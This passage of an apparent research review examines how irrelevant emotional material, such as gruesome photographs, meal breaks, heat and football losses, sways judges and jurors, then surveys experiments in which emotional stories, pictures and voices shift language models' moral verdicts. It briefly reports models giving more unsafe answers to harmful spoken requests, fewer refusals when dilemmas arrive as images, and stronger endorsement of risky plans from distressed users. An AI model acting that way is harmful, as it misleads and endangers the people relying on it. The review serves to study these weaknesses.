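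Gruesome photographs may also influence how people judge unrelated evidence. *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) used a civil case about a driver who lost a leg after hitting a guard rail. According to JD Supra's *Gruesome Injury Photos*, people who saw a photograph of the severed leg felt more disgust than people who only heard it described, and they then agreed more with other evidence for the driver, including evidence unrelated to the injury.

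The effect may also depend on the victim's race or ethnicity. In *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs*, photographs taken after death led White participants to convict more often when the victim was White or Latina, but not when she was Black. An average over all victims would understate the effect for some defendants and overstate it for others.

### How courts weigh a picture

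Courts can't divide photographs as neatly as the invariance test divides contexts into those that give a reason to change the verdict and those that don't. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove something in dispute. The word "substantially" makes the rule favour admitting the evidence.

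Probability theory gives one way to separate a photograph's value as evidence from its prejudicial effect. Suppose a defendant claims self-defence, and the other evidence makes it equally likely that he is lying or telling the truth. A photograph then shows that the wounds are in the victim's back, which is twice as likely if the defendant is lying. The odds that he is lying should rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67 percent. If jurors who see the photograph put the probability at 80 percent, their odds are 4:1, which is double what the photograph justifies, and the excess is prejudice.

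The same photograph can have a different value as evidence in another trial. If everyone agrees that the victim was murdered and the only question is who did it, wounds that would look the same whoever the killer was should not change the odds that the defendant is guilty. The photograph's value also depends on what jurors already know. If a pathologist has testified that the wounds are in the back, the photograph may add very little. An article in The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, argues that a photograph could count as prejudicial if it offers no unique information about the harm.

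Mock-jury experiments approximate this last situation by giving everyone the same written facts. The approximation is imperfect because a photograph can convey the brutality of an attack better than a paragraph, and some jurors may reasonably think that brutality bears on intent. Judges have tended to be less worried than psychologists. In a 1998 murder trial in New South Wales, Justice Dunford admitted photographs taken after the victim's death, reasoning that people see "blood and guts" on television every day and that jurors were unlikely to misuse the evidence. In a statement from his university, UNSW, Bright said that jurors seem unaware of how much such pictures affect them.

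### Photographs that prove nothing

Pictures can also change what people believe without upsetting them. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work. One group judged the claim that each celebrity was alive, and another the claim that each was dead. When the name was unfamiliar, people were more likely to accept either claim if it came with a photograph.

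This happened for both claims, which rules out the simplest explanation, that a picture of someone singing on stage makes her seem alive. A short verbal description had a similar effect, so the effect isn't limited to pictures. The photographs also made people more likely to believe general claims, such as the claim that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump.

Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) regard easier processing as the explanation with the most support. A photograph of a thermometer makes it easier to imagine and think about the claim that the liquid metal inside is magnesium, and people take that ease as a sign that the claim is true. This explanation resembles the affect-as-information theory, with a feeling of ease in place of disgust. A photograph could also affect a moral judgment indirectly, by changing what someone believes about the facts. For example, someone who sees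 a photograph of a bicycle might be readier to believe that a man took one without permission, and therefore judge him more harshly.

Newman's group has repeated the effect several times. Fenn, Newman and colleagues found that it could last for two days (*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time*, 2013). The effect has limits, though. Newman, Azad and colleagues asked people whether the prices of commodities such as manganese would rise or fall, and found that photographs increased belief in the positive claims but had little effect on the negative ones (*Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future*, 2016). Bogart, Loftus and colleagues gave people misleading information about an event, and adding photographs did not make them more likely to answer "true" (*Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*).

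The most important limit is that an illustrated claim apparently has to feel easier to process than the other claims a person judges. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (2015), Newman and others found the effect when each person judged some claims with related photographs and some without, but not when one group saw a related photograph with every claim and another group saw none. This makes it doubtful that ease of processing explains why neutral photographs raised convictions in the 2006 mock trial, where separate groups either saw pictures or didn't. Ease of processing could still have an effect within a trial if only one side illustrates its claims.

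Mental images may also affect moral judgments. In 2012 the psychologists Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene reported three experiments on dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. In the first, people who did better on a visual memory task relative to a matched verbal one were more likely to reject the sacrifice. In the second, participants did a memory task while considering the dilemmas. They were more willing to accept the sacrifice when the task was visual, which presumably interfered with forming mental images, than when it was verbal. In the third, people tended to picture the victim more vividly than the people who would be saved, which may explain these results.

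The images in these experiments came from the case itself, so the results don't show that irrelevant pictures change moral judgments. They do suggest how such pictures could, because a photograph that shows only the victim might have the same effect as imagining the victim more vividly than the other people involved. The finding that visual thinkers reject sacrifice more often is only a correlation, so the interference result is stronger evidence.

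### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The best-known claim from outside the laboratory concerns parole boards in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break.

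Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then defaulted to the easier option of refusing. The data offer little support for hunger in particular, which is the usual explanation in popular accounts. When the analysis included both the number of cases already heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted refusals. But the two measures rise together, so this is weak evidence for fatigue over hunger.

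Both explanations assume that the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the two were related. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each prison's group. These prisoners succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with a lawyer.

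This could produce a decline, but a smaller one than reported. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the success rate would fall only from 35 to 15 percent. Danziger and colleagues also replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found that the timing of breaks could help explain why favourable rulings became less common over a session. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who decided every case on its merits, heard cases in random order, and took a break when the next case looked too long to finish within the hour. The simulated judge granted 36 percent of requests overall, but the share she granted also fell steeply over a session.

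The success rate declines before the break because the judge postpones cases that are too long to finish. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. As a result, only about 13 percent of the cases that fit are favourable. She hears the longer cases first in the next session, which raises the success rate at its start.

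This simulation requires judges to roughly predict how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner still found a drop of about 15 percentage points without this foresight, compared with as much as 45 points with it. The 15-point drop came partly from the original decision to leave the last 5 percent of cases in each session out of the graph. The simulation also doesn't explain why success rates were so high at the very start of the day, when there is little reason to expect leftover cases.

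The size of the reported effect is a reason to doubt it. Glöckner calculates a d of 1.96, while a test of mental depletion with 2,142 people in 23 laboratories found a d of 0.04. The psychologist Daniël Lakens had also made this argument about the parole study, and Collins discusses it in *The "effect is too large" heuristic*. If a few hours without food or rest changed decisions this much, people in every workplace would have noticed long ago.

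Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole system again, using new data from 2005 to 2008. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) again found that judges refused parole more often the longer it had been since a break, though the pattern was weaker. The pattern held when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and they found little sign that judges were managing their time as Glöckner had proposed. A modest effect of case order now looks more likely than it did in 2016. However, the fall from 65 percent to almost nothing is not a credible estimate of fatigue's effect, and nobody has shown that food is the cause.

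### Hot days and asylum

The evidence about temperature has held up much less well. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, analysed about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. A 10°F increase in the day's temperature reduced the chance of a favourable decision by 1.07 percentage points, or 6.55 percent of the average rate, even though the judges sat in air-conditioned rooms.

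Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found several errors in the data. The court in Arlington, Virginia, was matched with weather from Arlington, Texas, and the temperature readings were listed in Greenwich time instead of local time. The data also included applications that people had withdrawn or abandoned, which no judge had decided. Correcting the locations and times reduced the estimate from 1.07 points to 0.67. Better handling of missing pollution data reduced it to 0.48, and keeping only real decisions reduced it to 0.39, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 1.12 points to a rise of 0.34.

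Spamann then extended the data to 1990–2019. Across about 607,000 decisions, a 10°F hotter day was associated with a 0.30 percentage point higher chance of asylum. The most cautious confidence interval still included zero, so Spamann didn't conclude that heat makes judges generous, but an effect as large as the original one was now implausible. Criminal sentences by federal judges from 1992 to 2003 showed no effect of temperature either.

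Heyes and Saberian (2022) replied in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*. They accepted several corrections but again found a fall, of 0.97 points, when they left out Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. Many of them had applied under a special provision for people fleeing forced sterilization or abortion, and Heyes and Saberian argued that judges decided such cases by different criteria.

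Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, sided with Spamann. One judge never granted Chinese applicants asylum and another did so 90 percent of the time, though judges should have treated these applicants alike if the provision had left little discretion. The reply's own method also showed that heat strongly helped Chinese applicants, which no one had predicted. Roodman also checked a secondary finding about parole in California. The corrected estimate was a fall of 3.57 points per 10°F for 2012 to 2015, but 0.42 for the next four years, well within the range of chance.

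The asylum study is no longer good evidence that heat affects judges' rulings, though heat might still affect rulings in some courts. Roodman lists later studies that found harsher outcomes on hot days in Texas and India, and one that found essentially no effect in New South Wales.

Cho and colleagues reported in 2017 that federal judges gave harsher sentences on "sleepy Mondays", just after the clocks go forward. The American Judges Association's *Forget About Getting Proper Sleep; You Will Not Hurt Anyone?* (2017) reproduces a critique by Spamann, who found no significant effect with better methods and noted that a second measure of harshness showed the opposite pattern.

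### Football losses and juvenile sentences

In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) studied 9,234 first-time young offenders whom Louisiana judges sentenced between 1996 and 2012. They compared sentences from the week after Louisiana State University (LSU) unexpectedly lost a football game with sentences from the week after it won as expected, using betting odds to identify which results were surprises. This design is better than simply comparing wins and losses because a game's result is close to random once the odds are taken into account.

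After LSU lost unexpectedly, sentences were 32 days longer; the average sentence was 514 days. Losses in close games and unexpected wins had no clear effect, nor did LSU's result the following Saturday or unexpected losses by five distant teams. The increase was 72 days for judges who had studied at LSU as undergraduates and 11 days for others, as one would expect if disappointment caused it. The increase was 43 days for Black defendants and 5 days for White defendants.

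Unexpected losses led to longer sentences but did not make judges more likely to put a young person in custody rather than on probation. The judge's mood is only one possible explanation. Lawyers and defendants follow football too, and a demoralized lawyer might argue a case badly. Eren and Mocan acknowledge they can't rule this out, though the difference between LSU graduates and other judges is evidence against it.

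A greater concern is that LSU had only 14 unexpected losses, which were followed by 781 of the sentences. The 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 58 extra days, and such intervals tend to be too narrow with so few games. The difference between LSU graduates and other judges is 61 days, with a standard error of about 32, which makes it borderline statistically. Unlike the temperature result, the finding has not been discredited, and Eren and Mocan cite a 2014 study by Chen and Spamann that linked asylum decisions to the results of local professional teams. It is reasonable to treat the LSU finding as suggestive until someone tests it on other games and courts.

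All of these court studies also share a selection problem. Researchers can compare court records with the weather, the time of day, sports results, and even defendants' birthdays and initials. Published studies have reported effects for both birthdays and initials. Some of these comparisons will show a pattern by chance, and those are more likely to be published. Roodman thinks this kind of filtering is the only viable explanation for the asylum result.

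### Mock verdicts and real ones

The photograph experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers randomly assign which picture each person sees. If people who see a wound in colour convict more often than people who see it in grey, the colour is responsible. But mock jurors typically read a short summary, and their verdicts don't send anyone to prison. In a real trial, jurors would see the same photograph along with days of testimony, and twelve of them would have to discuss the case. Those conditions could weaken the photograph's influence, or strengthen it if one upset juror persuaded the rest.

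Court records have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The sentences are real and the judges are experienced, but researchers did not assign the judges to be tired, hot or disappointed. The records concern fatigue, weather and football, so they also leave untested how a gruesome photograph affects a real jury. And because a court decides each case only once, researchers cannot rerun a hearing without the photograph or the lost game, or rerun it unchanged to measure the judge's noise floor.

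## Model experiments with emotional stories and pictures

A language model, unlike a court, can judge the same case many times, with or without an emotional story, and no run affects the next. Shaw and colleagues used this to run the closest equivalent of the disgust experiments on models. They placed "moral distractors", emotional stories or pictures irrelevant to the case, before moral questions and measured how the answers changed.

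### Sixty distractors

The team took 30 short texts and 30 photographs from two collections that psychologists had built to study emotion. Volunteers had rated how pleasant each item was, and the team used these ratings to choose ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative texts, and the same number of photographs in each category. In one positive text, someone wakes up rested on a Saturday, makes a sandwich and reads the newspaper. In a neutral one, someone brushes out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In a negative one, a drunk man who smells of urine and old sweat grabs someone's sleeve outside a train station.

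To keep the texts irrelevant, Shaw's team removed extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse a person from her usual duties. They also removed texts that taught a moral lesson or changed mood partway through. They left out photographs of people, animals and disasters. They rewrote the texts in the second person and put the word "Later" between each text and the case, to separate the two in time.

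The screening is careful but imperfect. The man at the station grabs a stranger, which is mildly wrong in itself, so the text could provoke disapproval as well as disgust. Landy and Goodwin raised the same objection to the toilet scene in *Trainspotting*.

The distractors came before questions from three test sets:

- MoralChoice has 1,367 short dilemmas with two possible actions. In 687 of them the better action is clear, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring him. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.
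- Norm Bank is a large collection of everyday situations, from which the team drew 500. The model judges each one good, acceptable or wrong.
- The third set has 250 long posts from r/AITA ("Am I the Asshole"), the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used.

Shaw and colleagues read the answer probabilities from the model's output and added together those for different ways of writing the same answer. If "A" has a probability of 0.70 and "a" has 0.05, for example, the first option gets 0.75. In MoralChoice they also asked every question twice, the second time with the options swapped, and averaged the results so that a bias toward the first option would not look like a moral preference.

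The main experiments used three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with three or four billion parameters each) and one larger commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Ambiguous and clear-cut choices

In the ambiguous dilemmas, the texts changed the probability of each choice by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points in either direction. But neutral texts had nearly as large an effect as emotional ones. Qwen3-4B's answers shifted by 20.2 points after neutral texts and 20.4 after negative ones, and GPT-4.1's by 10.2 and 11.4. These shifts are good evidence that the models' answers to hard dilemmas are unstable, but not that emotion is the reason.

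The clear-cut dilemmas are more informative because one action is plainly better. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of choosing that action. It includes two other sizes of Gemma that the team tested separately.

| Model | No text | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.5 |
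| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 91.0 | 93.9 | 90.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 87.9 |

Negative texts lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of making the moral choice by about 30 points, but neutral texts lowered it by 21. The negative content therefore accounts for only nine points, and that difference is barely significant (p = 0.046). The pleasant breakfast stories lowered the probability as much as the neutral texts did. For the other three main models, negative texts lowered the probability by one to three points compared with neutral texts, and only Qwen3-4B's difference was statistically significant.

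Llama's score may have fallen because the stories confused it, not because they made its choices less moral. The team averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that lost track of the question and always answered "A" would score 50 percent. If the stories made Llama do this in two-thirds of the dilemmas and changed nothing in the rest, its average would fall to about 65 percent, which is almost exactly what happened. Such confusion is plausible because the model is small and the station story is about 165 words long, while the dilemma after it is only a sentence or two.

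Confusion explains the results for Gemma-3-27B much less well. Neutral stories barely changed this model's probability of making the moral choice, but negative ones lowered it by 11 points. This is the best evidence in MoralChoice that emotional content has an effect of its own. It is also evidence against larger models being safe from the problem. The gap between negative and neutral texts was 14 points in the 1B version of Gemma, two in the 4B and 11 in the 27B. Size seemed to help more in the Qwen family, where the gap was 4.5 points in the smallest model and about one in the 32B model.

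### Judging other people

The effects were much larger on Norm Bank. Probabilities changed by 6 to 48 percentage points on average, depending on the model, the verdict and the kind of text, and this time the emotional content clearly mattered. The next table gives the average probability of the verdict "wrong", in percent.

| Model | No text | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
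| Gemma-3-4B | 51.3 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 75.4 |

All four models were more likely to answer "wrong" after a negative text than after a neutral one, by 24 to 53 points, and each difference was statistically significant. Each of the ten negative texts raised the average probability of "wrong" across models, so one unusual story can't explain the effect.

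Shaw and colleagues describe the effects as consistently smaller in GPT-4.1 than in Llama. That is true in MoralChoice but not in Norm Bank, where GPT-4.1's rise of 25 points over neutral texts is slightly larger than Llama's. Part of the difference between the two tests may come from different starting probabilities. GPT-4.1 makes the moral choice in clear-cut dilemmas almost every time, which leaves little room for a visible change. Odds allow a rough comparison between the tests. From neutral to negative texts, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing the worse action in MoralChoice rose about fivefold, from roughly 1 in 370 to 1 in 70, and its odds of answering "wrong" in Norm Bank rose about fourfold. The MoralChoice change was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but a small change in percentage points near 100 percent is weak evidence that the texts have little effect on the model.

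Gemma-3-4B judged 99.7 percent of situations to be wrong, including ones it would otherwise have called good, so its verdicts no longer depended on the case. The story was in the system prompt, followed by an instruction to evaluate "the following scenario", and a small model might have evaluated the drunk man in the story instead. That mistake seems less likely in GPT-4.1, which also became much harsher.

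On the Reddit posts, the texts again changed some verdicts, by up to 28 points on average, but in no consistent direction. Qwen3-4B, which had become harsher on Norm Bank, became more lenient towards the person who wrote the post. Its probability of finding that person at fault fell from 63 percent after neutral texts to 37 percent after negative ones. GPT-4.1 became slightly harsher, though not significantly, and Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed.

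Shaw and colleagues suggest that emotional texts have less predictable effects when a post already contains a lot of irrelevant detail. The forum's verdicts could also make the effects less predictable, because "not the asshole" means that the other party is to blame, so a harsher judge might condemn either side. The harshest verdict, which blames everyone, was more common after negative texts than after neutral ones in all four models, but the difference was less than one point in three of them. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was nearly seven points but not significant.

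### Pictures

The team tested photographs only on MoralChoice, with Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen3-VL-4B. In ambiguous dilemmas, pictures changed the probabilities by 7 to 17 points on average, but a picture of a wall had nearly as much effect as a picture of garbage. In clear-cut dilemmas, negative pictures lowered the probability of the moral choice by 0.5 to 1.4 points compared with neutral ones, which is a statistically reliable but tiny difference.

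Pictures had less effect than texts even within the same model. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the gap between negative and neutral was 1.4 points with pictures and 3.5 with texts. It is also less certain that the pictures were irrelevant. The prompt included the sentence "Later, you see the scene in the image" just before the dilemma, so a model could take a rubbish heap in the picture as the setting of the dilemma.

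Pictures can affect how models behave as well as what they choose in a dilemma. In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) had six models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The models first received unrelated pictures of either kindness or selfishness. Five of the six betrayed their partner more often after the selfish pictures. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in an average of 14 of 200 rounds after the selfish pictures and 3 after the kind ones. For Qwen 2.5 VL, the averages were 77 and 60.

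Here too, adding any picture sometimes mattered more than what it showed. Pixtral-12B betrayed its partner in 74 rounds with no picture, 126 after kind pictures and 147 after selfish ones.

### When the story is about "you"

The stories in the text experiments are about "you", and the MoralChoice questions that follow are about what "you" would do. A model could therefore treat the story as information about the person acting. One example of Qwen3-4B's written reasoning supports this. After a story about a roommate who didn't value cleanliness, the model wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and that this might influence the decision.

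A person's bad morning is evidence about what she would probably do. On this reading, the model mistakenly predicts what she would do instead of judging what she should do. Shaw and colleagues similarly suggest that training a model to produce likely text may conflict with training it to behave well, because people in stories often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour.

In Norm Bank, "you" are the judge rather than the person acting. On the same reading, the model would be predicting how someone who had just escaped the drunk man would judge other people. Much human writing portrays people in a bad mood as harsh judges, and a model could reproduce that idea whether or not it is true.

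In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several open models emotional personas and scenes and told them to simulate the feeling. The moral cases included the six stories that Wheatley and Haidt had used with hypnotized participants. Simulating disgust made the models condemn the acts more. Norbert Schwarz, who helped develop the affect-as-information theory, is a coauthor of the paper.

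The models' written reasoning, however, was mostly calm. They used the emotion as a premise, as in "because I feel X, I choose Y". The results could also be more extreme than any seen in people. For example, a Qwen3 model told to simulate even mild fear almost never gambled. Tak and colleagues call this pattern "thinking about emotion" and compare it to applying a folk theory of what emotions do. A feeling is also supposed to influence people more when its source isn't obvious, but these prompts named the emotion.

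One could test this reading directly by making the story about a stranger. If a model takes the story as information about the actor or the judge, a drunk man grabbing somebody else's sleeve should have much less effect. Shaw's team didn't try this, but researchers have tried it with simpler, non-moral material.

### Leakage outside morality

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon semantic leakage. They gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". In another example, a prompt about a man who likes koalas led to a continuation in which he eats eucalyptus leaves. The team wrote 109 prompts like these and compared each continuation with one from a control prompt that left out the added concept. They counted a leak whenever the continuation was closer in meaning to that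 concept than the control continuation was. Without leakage, this should happen half the time. Across 13 models it happened 61 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) tests whether an irrelevant fact about one person affects a model's answer about another. Its prompts say that Henry likes koalas, then ask about either Henry's favourite food or Michael's. The fact still leaked into the answer when the question was about Michael. This suggests that a story can affect a model's answer even if the model doesn't take the story to be about the actor, although moral verdicts might behave differently from answers about favourite foods.

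The emotional tone of an unrelated sentence can also leak into a model's writing. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, put a pleasant or unpleasant sentence before the start of an unrelated one, as in "I missed the morning bus again. The music sounded". A separate program then rated the emotional tone of the model's continuation. In 65 to 77 percent of the hand-written cases, this continuation was closer in tone to the added sentence than one generated without it. A figure of 50 percent would mean no leakage. Unpleasant sentences generally leaked more than pleasant ones, which matches the stronger effect of negative stories on moral judgments.

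These percentages measure how often the tone changes in the expected direction, not how much it changes, so a 70 percent rate could consist entirely of slight differences. It is also debatable whether all of this is an error, since neighbouring sentences in ordinary writing are usually related. After "She received an angry phone call", a painting that reveals a dark secret makes a better story than one that reveals a pleasant meadow. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) acknowledges that leakage may help keep a text coherent. Coherence does not justify leakage in moral judgments, because the mood of the preceding paragraph should not affect how a bicycle theft is judged.

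Findings conflict on how model size affects leakage. Smilga found that smaller models generally had less semantic leakage, while Köprü and colleagues found that leakage of tone mostly declined as models grew, though the largest model they tested had only eight billion parameters. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how a frontier model will behave.

Leakage could explain the moral results without any special sensitivity to morality, and Shaw and colleagues leave that possibility open. The story would have to make the negative option itself seem a better fit. Gloomy stories making gloomy words more likely couldn't explain the results, because the models answered with letters, which have no emotional tone.

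In studies of non-moral questions, the effects of irrelevant context range from slight to large. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that unrelated text changed between 17 and 36 percent of answers on four sets of questions about images, so neither emotion nor morality is necessary for large effects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that a fixed emotional opening usually changed accuracy on ordinary benchmarks only slightly. Norm Bank's jump of 24 to 53 points is much larger, but many benchmark questions have a definite answer that a model has either learned or not. A fairer comparison would put the same negative stories before matters of taste, such as whether a meal sounds good. If "bad" became as common there as "wrong" did in Norm Bank, the effect would apply to evaluation in general, not just moral judgment.

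### Anxious text and tone of voice

Researchers have tried to induce emotions in models since at least 2023, when Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues published *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. They gave models a psychiatric anxiety questionnaire and found that anxious text raised the scores. It also increased bias on a test of attitudes such as racism and ageism, and the increase was larger when the text was more anxious. The results show that emotional text can change several kinds of answer at once. They don't establish that the models were anxious, because the questionnaire scores are themselves text the models produced.

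Emotion is easier to separate from content in speech, because an actor can read the same sentence angrily or sadly. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) used harmful requests that varied in emotion but kept the same words and speaker characteristics. Some emotions led to far more unsafe answers than others, and moderate intensity often led to the most. These results concern refusal rather than moral judgment.

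A model can also ignore a speaker's voice when the voice should affect its decision. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested recent audio models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, on such decisions. The models did worse with emotional delivery than with other vocal cues, even when a written note described how the speaker sounded. An audio model that gives the same moral verdict whatever the speaker's tone might therefore be insensitive to emotion in speech rather than good at setting it aside.

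### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models with different materials. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added an emotion to thousands of first-person descriptions of everyday acts, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated each act from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed much less, rising 0.12 with positive emotions and falling 0.24 with negative ones. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings fell slightly with both kinds of emotion.

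The emotion in these sentences is arguably relevant to the judgment. Some of them say that the narrator acted "out of" an emotion, which makes it a motive, and many people would judge an act done out of compassion differently from the same act done out of anger. The results for single emotions are consistent with this. Remorse, although unpleasant, made acts more acceptable to the models, and relief could make them less acceptable, as if the models treated remorse as a sign of conscience and relief as a sign that the narrator had got away with something. Four human raters who judged 100 of the situations didn't show the models' pattern, but four people are too few to establish how people in general would judge them.

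In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A user tells the model about a risky plan, such as quitting an office job to write full time on an income of $75 a month from essays. In one version, the user gives the facts over several turns without emotion. In another, the user gives the same facts over the same number of turns but is burnt out and desperate. Another model scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100.

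Distress raised the average score from 18.6 to 31.5. The increase was significant in five of the six models, including GPT-5.5 (8 to 21) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (25 to 48). Claude Opus 4.8 went from 10 to 7, a drop that could be due to chance. The unemotional conversation is a good control because it rules out the length of the exchange as the cause, but the experiment used only three plans. The scoring also counted a supportive tone as encouragement, so some of the increase may be kindness towards a distressed person rather than approval of the plan. Burnout is also arguably a reason to leave a job, even if it isn't a reason to expect success as a writer.

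So emotional context can still change the advice of models from 2026, but this was career advice rather than moral judgment. Shaw's experiment included no Claude or Gemini models, and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The only tests of GPT-5 models are the related ones by Saim and Jiang and by Shin and colleagues. The current generations, GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude 5, appear not to have been tested with any emotional distractors.

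## Model experiments that move a dilemma into an image or add an image

Shaw and colleagues found that placing emotional pictures before clear-cut dilemmas changed the models' choices by only about one percentage point compared with neutral pictures. Other experiments have found much larger effects of images, but most of them changed how the case itself was presented, or added something that expresses a view about it, rather than adding an irrelevant image.

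The bicycle theft can illustrate the difference. A researcher could put the whole story into a picture, with the text beside a drawing of the man in the yard. She could also show a photograph of the theft with a green tick in the corner, or describe the theft in words and attach a photograph of a bus. Only the bus is clearly irrelevant. The drawing mostly moves the same case from text into an image, and the tick resembles somebody's opinion of the act.

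### The same dilemma as text, caption or picture

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, wrote a program that generates moral dilemmas, each as a short description and as a scene that looks like a simple video game. They produced 84,240 samples and tested six models, which had to answer yes or no to questions about whether to act. Each dilemma came in three forms:

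- In text mode, the model reads the short description.
- In caption mode, the model first describes the picture and copies out the writing in it. It then answers from its own text, without the picture.
- In image mode, the model receives the picture, which contains both the scene and the written dilemma.

A caption is much longer than the original description because it also covers the scenery and the characters' appearance. Neither text mode nor caption mode includes a picture, so if a model answers differently in the two, the added detail is the likely cause. Caption and image modes give roughly the same information, so a difference between those answers probably arises because the model has to extract the information from a picture.

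In one set of dilemmas, the team varied only the numbers of lives at stake, from sacrificing ten people to save one to sacrificing one to save ten. In text mode, Llama-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 as the trade became more favourable, and caption mode gave similar results for most models. In image mode, Llama's probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B's probability of acting went from near 0.1 in text to near 1.0 in images. Gemini-2.5-flash was about as sensitive to the numbers in images as in text.

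Llama's flat response is most clearly wrong when the choice is whether to sacrifice ten people to save one. Hardly any moral theory supports doing so, yet Llama's probability of doing it roughly tripled in image mode. Llama also became more reluctant to kill one person to save ten, but that isn't plainly a mistake, because refusing to do so is a respectable position.

LLaVA's jump may reflect a change in its default answer to any yes-or-no question rather than in its moral judgment. Its answers hardly depended on the numbers in any mode, and it went from nearly always answering "no" to nearly always answering "yes". Rewording the questions so that "yes" meant leaving things alone would help show whether its default had changed.

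The pictures also weakened other distinctions. When a plan used someone's harm as a means of saving others, Llama's odds of acting were about a third lower in text but about 6 percent higher in images. In text, the models also preferred saving humans to animals, young people to old people and women to men, but nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero in images. Yang and colleagues treat this as a loss of values, which is fair for the preference for humans over animals, but it isn't obviously worse to stop preferring women to men.

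The comparison between captions and images also doesn't isolate the effect of vision as well as intended. The caption instructions required the model to include the consequences and the moral conflict, so it wrote an analysis of the dilemma before it answered. In image mode, it had to answer immediately. Some of the difference may therefore come from the benefit of writing out what is at stake.

Misreading is a less likely explanation for the results on numbers. When the team asked the models to copy out the text in those images, every model's copy was at least 95 percent similar to the original. But on a separate set of trolley problems, the similarity for GPT-4o-mini fell to 67 percent, partly because it sometimes refused to copy the text, so its results there are less reliable.

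Yang and colleagues also argue that images bypass safety training, citing a collapse in Gemini's refusals. But Gemini rarely refused even in text. Its refusal rate fell from 1.06 percent in text to 0.51 percent in images on one set of dilemmas, and from 0.55 to 0.06 percent on another. The team had switched off the adjustable safety filters to keep refusals low.

This experiment applies the invariance test, because a dilemma deserves the same verdict whether it is presented as text or as a picture. However, it tests consistency between formats, so a model could fail it and still be good at ignoring an irrelevant photograph.

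### Non-moral questions in a picture

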